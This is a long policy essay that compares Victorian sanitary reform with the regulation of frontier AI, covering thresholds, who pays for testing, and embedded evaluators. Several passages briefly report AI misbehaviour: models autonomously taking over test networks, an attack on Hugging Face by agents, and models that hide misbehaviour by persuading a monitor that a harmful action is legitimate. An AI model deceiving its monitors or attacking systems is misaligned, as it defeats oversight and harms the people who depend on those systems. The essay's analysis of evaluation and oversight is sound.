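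A country that refuses to regulate frontier AI resembles Hamburg, which put off filtering its water while no imperial law could make it act. Germany eventually passed such a law, but no parliament can legislate for both the United States and China. All three positions assume a central authority, so none applies directly between countries. Countries would have to agree on rules or copy one another's, and copying can be slow, as it was when Hamburg followed Altona in filtering its water.

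It is a mistake to switch between these comparisons within an argument. If developers are reluctant to take precautions, that is a reason to regulate them but not to override California's law, because Congress could regulate developers and leave that law in place.

### Death rates and test scores

The trigger in the 1848 Act was an average of more than 23 deaths a year per 1,000 people. That rate measured harm that had already happened and meant much the same thing in every town, and no measure of AI risk does both.

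Capability tests are the closest thing frontier AI has to a common measure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, builds simulated computer networks and tells models to take them over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model soon finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first to solve a second network.

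The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer".

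The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the safeguards that apply in public use. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports different results from another set of tests. The model's success rate on "Hard" hacking challenges was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved an "Elite" one. A regulator could therefore conclude that GPT-6 Astra nearly always succeeds or that it never does, depending on whether they looked only at Zero Energy or only at the Elite challenges.

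Test scores may also be a poor guide to harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But one launch without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, just as years without cholera were weak evidence that a town's water was clean.

Some tests become too easy to measure progress as models improve. AISI has a set of shorter hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours, and by May the best models were solving nearly all of the long tasks in that set. The institute limits how much text a model can process on each task, partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to show a trend.

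Incident reports measure actual harm, as death rates did, but they miss a lot. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, points out that AI incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, so they record only what someone noticed and chose to report. Incident counts also need to be compared with how much AI is used. In a hypothetical case, if reported incidents rose from 10 to 30 a year while use of AI grew sixfold, reports per use would have halved.

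Tempest-Walters suggests learning from epidemiologists, who can identify a danger before anyone understands how it works. Snow did this with contaminated water, and Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll did it with smoking and lung cancer. But researchers first need to measure the same thing in the same way. Cholesterol tests were too inconsistent to compare populations until more than 500 laboratories adopted a common reference method.

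Under the proposal, one AI model would score another's professional advice on how well it fits the relevant policy and evidence. In a small trial on 19 rheumatology cases, the judging model scored each piece of advice twice and gave the same evidence score 81 per cent of the time. However, it rated a board of specialists slightly below GPT-4 on evidence, partly because it gave no credit for evidence outside one guideline. Chadwick's average age at death had a similar weakness, since anyone could reproduce his figure but it did not measure the "chance of life". Tempest-Walters also accepts that a judging model might share the faults of the model it judges, a problem that epidemiologists do not usually have with their instruments.

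Poor measurement weakens the case for using a fixed number to trigger compulsion, because a company could reasonably dispute the number. But it strengthens Mill's case for a central office that collects and compares results, since measurement would be even worse if each of the fifty states used a different test.

### The pace of change

England took 27 years to get from its first great Public Health Act to its second, whereas about eight months separated the first success on AISI's small test network from the results on its hardest one. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed better than either trend predicted.

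This pace is a reason not to wait for local experiments, since Bolton's rule on reporting diseases took 22 years to become compulsory everywhere. A national regulator could act sooner, but only if it could also revise its rules, because a law that named particular tests might soon cover the wrong models.

The contrast is smaller than the dates suggest. Towns had to dig up streets, while a developer can change a safeguard for all its users at once. The federal government took two models out of public use in June without waiting for a new law. AISI cautions that its figures do not show how well models would perform against defended systems in the real world, so harm may grow more slowly than capability.

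### Developers and model weights can move

An AI developer that dislikes one state's rules could move to another state, and perhaps abroad, which an English town that disliked the General Board could not do. The developer would still need chips, staff and customers. Model weights are easier to move than a company, and a developer that publishes them cannot get them back.

Small models may also fall outside rules written for large ones. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Its developer used about 3 per cent of the computing power that would have brought it under SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed. R1 reportedly cost $6.3 million to train, below the bill's $100 million threshold, yet it scored higher on one test than frontier models from a few months earlier.

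The main problem with leaving AI safety to localities is that developers can move, so a strict state could lose its developers and still face the danger from their models. A national regulator has the same problem with foreign developers. It can set conditions for selling a model in its market, as the European Union does, but these would not stop someone who had already downloaded the weights from using them.

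### Developers know more than their regulators

Central engineers in the 1850s made mistakes, but they usually had more experience with drains than town councils did. AI regulators, by contrast, usually know less about models than the developers they regulate. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with energy companies, whose internal documents discussed the risks of climate change, and tobacco companies, which drowned out independent research on cancer. They do not claim that AI developers have the same motives, and they note that many developers have published safety frameworks, but they still want outsiders to check what developers say.

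AISI has closed some of the gap by testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release and with the safeguards off, but this would have been hard without OpenAI's help. An inspector under the 1848 Act, by contrast, could examine witnesses on oath. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a report from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommended giving AISI and British regulators a firmer basis in law.

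Mill wanted to centralize knowledge because the government in London could learn from every town. AI companies hold most of the knowledge to begin with, but a regulator could still compare several developers that keep secrets from one another. This favours a central regulator that sets goals and checks results over one that prescribes a design, as Chadwick did with his sewer pipes.

### Harm that nobody can undo

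People died from drinking water contaminated with sewage, but London could still replace a sewer that collapsed. Some people fear AI disasters so large that nobody would get a second attempt. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "potentially irreversible harms" but say experts disagree about how likely they are.

The case for local experiments depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. If there is a real possibility that a frontier AI model could cause harm too severe for that, this supports a central power to stop a model before release. The argument for such a power does not extend to harms that courts can remedy, such as those from an unfair hiring tool.

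Central decisions can also be hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers wrote its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, which left security weaknesses that still caused trouble decades later. A poor national standard for AI might last just as long if every developer built its systems around it.

### Steamboats, meat and red flags

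Steamboats are in some ways a closer match for frontier AI than sewers are, because private companies were selling something dangerous. *Boiler Wrecks* uses their history to argue for central oversight by people with technical expertise. In 1838 Congress required inspections, but it left district judges to choose the inspectors and did not define a safe boiler. Judges struggled to find inspectors who understood steamboats and had no money invested in them. In 1852 at least seventy people died in the *Henry Clay* disaster, after the steamboat set out with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats.

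Congress passed detailed standards 33 days later but still relied on local officials to apply them. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. An Act of 1871 finally created a national inspection service, whose duties later passed to the Coast Guard.

The sequence fits the argument for strong central authority, but the note gives no accident rates from before and after 1871. Its source for accidents between 1852 and 1871 is a book published in 1846. Railways may also have made the rivers safer by taking passengers away from steamboats. A boiler is easier to test than an AI model, because an inspector can fill it with water under pressure and see whether it holds.

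The note's other examples support different conclusions. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, American officials had to find harmful products after they went on sale, which is an argument for approval before release. The Meat Inspection Act of the same year put federal inspectors in packing plants. The largest meat companies opposed it at first, then supported it because it would restore public trust at the taxpayers' expense. The act also burdened their smaller competitors, and critics fear that rules the leading AI companies support would do the same.

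Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865 shows how central rules can become outdated if they do not change. It required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and it limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament wrote the law for steam engines that could weigh 14 tons, but it later applied to motor cars that weighed about one ton.

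### Medicines, finance and online platforms

Davies and Smakman studied British regulation of medicines, financial services and carbon emissions, which they admit "do not map neatly" onto AI. They recommend independent regulators who have legal powers, design their own tests instead of using the industry's, and monitor products after release. They also found that giving a regulator a second duty to promote innovation or competitiveness could compromise safety without much public benefit. Their findings support a strong centre, though one in which several independent bodies check one another. But all three regimes have survived, so studying them cannot show whether regimes that collapsed, like the General Board, had the same features.

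Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, apply lessons from the nineteenth-century fight against epidemics to online platforms. In their comparison, posts are the water, websites are the pumps, and platform auditors are the health inspectors. They argue that reformers agreed on a goal, preventing mass deaths, and had statistics to judge their progress long before they knew what caused disease. They think this history suggests the need for an agency to set similar targets for platforms, perhaps starting with mental health and trust in society.

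Lubin and Gilbert are right that governments can act on a danger they do not fully understand. But they treat miasma theory as mainly an excuse for doing nothing, although Chadwick used it to demand sewers. They also make the reformers sound more united than they were. Chadwick and Farr argued over whether to count hunger as a cause of death, and Alison wanted better poor relief. People disagree even more about which harms from AI matter most, so a regulator may have no single measure of harm that everyone wants it to reduce.

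### What one case can support

The lessons all these writers draw depend on the examples they chose. Someone arguing for a strong regulator can pick steamboats, while an opponent can pick the red flag. Bommasani and colleagues tried to limit this problem by focusing on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, but they still had to decide which industries to study.

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. Birmingham shows that a town could spend heavily on improvements without an order from London, and Hamburg shows that a rich city could put off a precaution its neighbour had already taken. A case can also show how something happens, such as how an expiry date let a small majority bring down the General Board, but it cannot show how often that would happen elsewhere.

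England had hundreds of local boards, so researchers such as Chapman could compare towns that borrowed a lot with towns that borrowed little. But it had only one General Board, so researchers can't test how the board would have fared in 1854 under someone more tactful than Chadwick. The evidence about central authorities is therefore much weaker than the evidence about towns, even though the argument over AI is mostly about central authorities.

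## Design choices that decide whether an expert regime lasts

Two failed health boards are too few to show what makes a central authority last, but political scientists have studied many other reforms. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows laws that the U.S. Congress passed to benefit the general public over the objections of narrower groups. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but later Congresses added new tax breaks. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, survived. Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines invested in networks that depended on the new rules. Patashnik concluded that a reform tends to last if it breaks up the institutions its opponents could use to reverse it, and if people invest on the assumption that it will continue.

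In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argued that the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won unusual freedom in the early twentieth century because they had supporters in many groups and a reputation for doing things nobody else could do. This made it risky for politicians to overrule them.

Both ideas fit sanitary reform fairly well. Local boards of health had borrowed money, hired staff and connected houses to sewers, so many people would have lost something if Parliament had closed them. The General Board had fewer visible results. AI safety rules may also produce little that lasts, because a developer can switch off a safeguard or dismiss evaluators in a day. Carpenter's agencies built their reputations over decades, and an AI regulator is unlikely to have that long.

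### An expiry date or permanent powers

Opponents of the General Board and the National Board only had to block renewal. Supporters of central compulsion would therefore want permanent powers, since a developer facing an expensive rule might otherwise stall until the law expired. Supporters of local control would want an expiry date, so that Congress would have to renew its case for taking powers from the states. People who want central standards and state enforcement could make the federal regulator permanent but any override of state law temporary.

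An expiry date helps whoever prefers what happens when the law lapses. If a regulator's power to block models expires, developers go back to deciding for themselves. When an override of state laws expires, the states can regulate again unless developers persuade Congress to extend it. The House draft would put that burden on developers, because its override would last three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

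Permanent powers can also preserve bad rules. Congress could reduce that risk by making the regulator review each standard every two years, with the standard staying in force during the review. Opponents could then force a debate about a standard, but they couldn't end the standard just by blocking a vote.

### A minister or an independent board

Unlike the General Board, the Local Government Board had a minister who both controlled and defended it, and it lasted 48 years. Supporters of central compulsion might still disagree about whether a minister should control the experts. Chadwick would probably have wanted experts whom politicians could not overrule, but a regulator that blocks a popular AI model will need a politician to defend it.

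In the United States, that politician would be a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models while the administration was fighting the company in court, so developers have some reason to prefer an independent commission. Supporters of local control would rather leave decisions to officials voters can remove, such as elected state attorneys general.

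In a combined system, technical staff could publish their findings on a model before a cabinet secretary decides whether to block it. The secretary could still ignore the findings, but not without the public knowing. This would have partly addressed John Simon's complaint that officials could decide when to consult the ministry's doctors.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is closest to the ministerial model, since two political appointees lead it. Senate negotiators have not agreed on who should run the tests. Stan notes that the Commerce Department already has its own AI safety researchers. Carpenter's work suggests building on a group like that, because a new body would have to earn its reputation while making its most controversial decisions.

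### What should trigger compulsion

The 1848 Act let the General Board intervene after a petition or where the death rate was high. AI laws often apply based on how much computing is used to train a model. California's frontier law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training, so it knows whether the law will apply.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of about five to fourteen months.

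Suppose a developer trains a model today with just over 10²⁶ operations. If the number of operations needed keeps halving every eight months, a new model could match it after *t* months with 10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/8) operations. The table shows how long developers who stayed below the threshold would take to catch up.

| Computing used by the smaller model | Share of the threshold | Months to catch up, halving every 8 months | Months to catch up, halving every 4 months |
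|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 90% | 1 | less than 1 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ (the European Union's threshold) | 10% | 27 | 13 |

The last column allows for faster progress since 2023. According to a letter from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland business to a British parliamentary committee (White, 2026), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. Some of that improvement may come from larger training runs, so four months is only a guess at the effect on efficiency.

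Lawmakers could change the number, but they would first have to decide which models it should cover. They would have to lower it to keep covering every model as capable as today's. At the eight-month rate, it would fall to an eighth of its original level, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, in two years. If they wanted to cover only the most advanced models, they would have to raise it. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the computing used in training was growing more than fourfold a year, so the number would have to rise to at least 1.6 × 10²⁷ over the same two years.

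A trigger based on capability avoids this problem. The June executive order uses hacking ability, and the Senate draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. However, a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until after training, and people may disagree about the results.

Anthropic has its own early warning threshold for models that could automate research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold.

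The company's public statements also left out some of its uncertainty. In August it said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report, where the company also said that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. In Victorian towns, the Registrar-General's office counted the deaths, so a town could not present its death rate this favourably.

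Supporters of central compulsion would probably use both kinds of trigger and let the regulator add any dangerous model that fell below the threshold. Supporters of local control would let each state choose, so that one badly chosen threshold did not weaken the law everywhere. In a combined system, a national computing threshold could determine which models needed testing, and the test results could determine what else the developer had to do. States could set lower thresholds for their own rules. *Certified Safe* proposes a computing threshold for entry to its approval process, but lists the threshold's possible inadequacy as one of the scheme's five main difficulties.

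### Who pays

English towns borrowed more for sewers when loans were cheap, and ratepayers often resisted when they had to pay. AI developers face a similar cost for outside testing. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this testing, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

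Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, although Anthropic itself thinks evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. It would prefer the money to come from government or from a fund with several contributors, but neither source exists yet, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. By contrast, the non-profit Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

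Supporters of central compulsion could have developers pay a levy to the regulator, which would choose the evaluators. A levy of 0.1 per cent of annual revenue would take $50 million from a company with revenue of $50 billion and $500,000 from one with revenue of $500 million, so it would burden small developers less than a fixed audit fee. Supporters of local control would have each state pay for its own inspectors. This would keep the cost visible to the state's voters, but few states could afford many experts. A combined system could copy the grants that covered half of a medical officer's salary when central government had approved the appointment.

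Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Accenture's investment could also make the rules last longer, if Patashnik is right. A firm that has spent $1 billion preparing to evaluate models has a strong reason to oppose repealing a law that requires evaluations, but less reason to care whether the evaluations find anything.

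### Exemptions and other ways to comply

Infant vaccination held up after 1898, when objecting parents had to convince magistrates, but fell after 1907, when they only had to sign a declaration. Leicester contained an outbreak largely by a method the law had not prescribed.

The European Union's AI Act similarly lets a developer show that it meets its duties either by following a code of practice or by satisfying the Commission through other adequate means. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but this did not exempt it from the law. Europe's arrangement is therefore closer to the English law of 1898 than to that of 1907.

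Supporters of central compulsion would allow few alternative methods, because one company's mistake could harm everyone. Supporters of local control would let states decide which methods to accept, and some would leave the choice to developers. In a combined system, the regulator would specify the required result and let developers choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule might require model weights to be safe from criminal hackers, and a developer could use any security system that withstood attacks by a team the regulator hired.

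Accepting alternatives works best when failures show up quickly. Leicester could count its smallpox cases every week, but a developer's unusual safeguard might seem to work for years before a rare and serious failure. So the regulator would have good reason to accept alternatives more readily for incident reporting than for preventing a biological attack.

### Who inspects, and who may publish

The General Board of Health published its inspectors' reports, but the embedded evaluators who now see most of what happens inside AI companies work under contracts with those companies.

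Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also check whether a company's monitoring covers every use of its models.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The six evaluators can use roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to 春夏冬, they do not see customer data, confidential legal advice or, usually, details of how the company designs its models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. METR can tell the public how much access it had. Some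 of Anthropic's other evaluators need its approval to publish.

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication under the arrangements in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of three of the arrangements at the two companies differ in important ways.

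| Evaluator | Access | What the company can remove | Other limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of the company's risk assessors | Information in agreed categories, as judged by Anthropic | No veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
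| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first project at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) said this looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole but said it did not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

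Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is essential.

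Evaluators have been able to publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

Independent assessors have found it harder to publish their evidence than their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from this report, a broader right than it had described in October.

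Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. White refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other developers move faster, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish the information does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it secret. OpenAI has already agreed to a similar arrangement. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, although that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

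A law could settle the dispute. Supporters of central compulsion would want government inspectors to have a legal right to see everything, a right the UK's AI Security Institute lacks. Supporters of local control would want several evaluators, answering to different states or clients, so that no single body decided what the public learned. A combined system could license private evaluators and require them to send every full report to the regulator. The public would get a redacted version with a description of what was missing. This would protect trade secrets while letting the regulator, and not only the company, check the evidence.

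### Changing standards when the science changes

London's officials took about 17 years to accept Snow's explanation of cholera, and the people who judged his evidence believed the older theory. In American drug regulation, the problem was instead that Congress strengthened the regulator only after people had been hurt, both in 1938 and in 1962. In 1937 more than 100 people died from a liquid drug that its maker had checked for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. *Certified Safe* describes how Congress then required evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress extended this to 180 days and required evidence that drugs worked.

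Supporters of central compulsion would let a regulator change technical standards without waiting for Congress. *Certified Safe* goes further and would have the regulator write requirements for each model during its training. The rules could then keep up with the science, but two developers might face different requirements, and the one with the harder test would suspect favouritism. Publishing the reasons for each requirement would help reduce that suspicion.

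Supporters of local control would rely on states to try different rules and drop the ones that failed. In a combined system, a central office would compare the results and revise the national minimum on a fixed timetable. California already has part of this system. Its frontier law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update definitions such as the 10²⁶ threshold, but the legislature has to make the change.

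Revision also depends on whether critics can get the data, as Snow did from the General Register Office. Through its access to Anthropic, METR found in October that a benchmark used there to test models' ability to hide misbehaviour missed some methods, including persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Real incidents had since shown models using such methods. If a law had required developers to pass that benchmark, the law would already have needed changing.

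### Public concern and organised support

Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of Americans held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. A September poll by Quinnipiac University found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

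Opinion was more evenly divided three years earlier, at least in California. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 people there in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. The questions differ too much between the surveys to measure a trend.

These poll answers don't show that people would defend a particular law, or how many would change their vote over AI. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still object when the government withdraws a model they use at work. Patashnik's research suggests that the public often stops paying attention after a reform passes, while the groups that lost money keep working to weaken it.

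Even emergencies did not create lasting support for Victorian health measures. Gloucester's voters elected opponents of vaccination soon after the city's epidemic, and Parliament refused to renew the General Board of Health while cholera was in London.

AI safety rules have some organised supporters, including advocacy groups, evaluators and the company employees who signed the July letter. But the employees depend on AI companies for their jobs, and many evaluators depend on them for access. State attorneys general would be more independent allies, and would have a stronger reason to defend a federal law that they could enforce. Businesses that buy AI could matter even more. If hospitals and banks bought only models that had passed the regulator's tests, and insurers charged less to cover them, they would all have something to lose if Congress weakened the tests.
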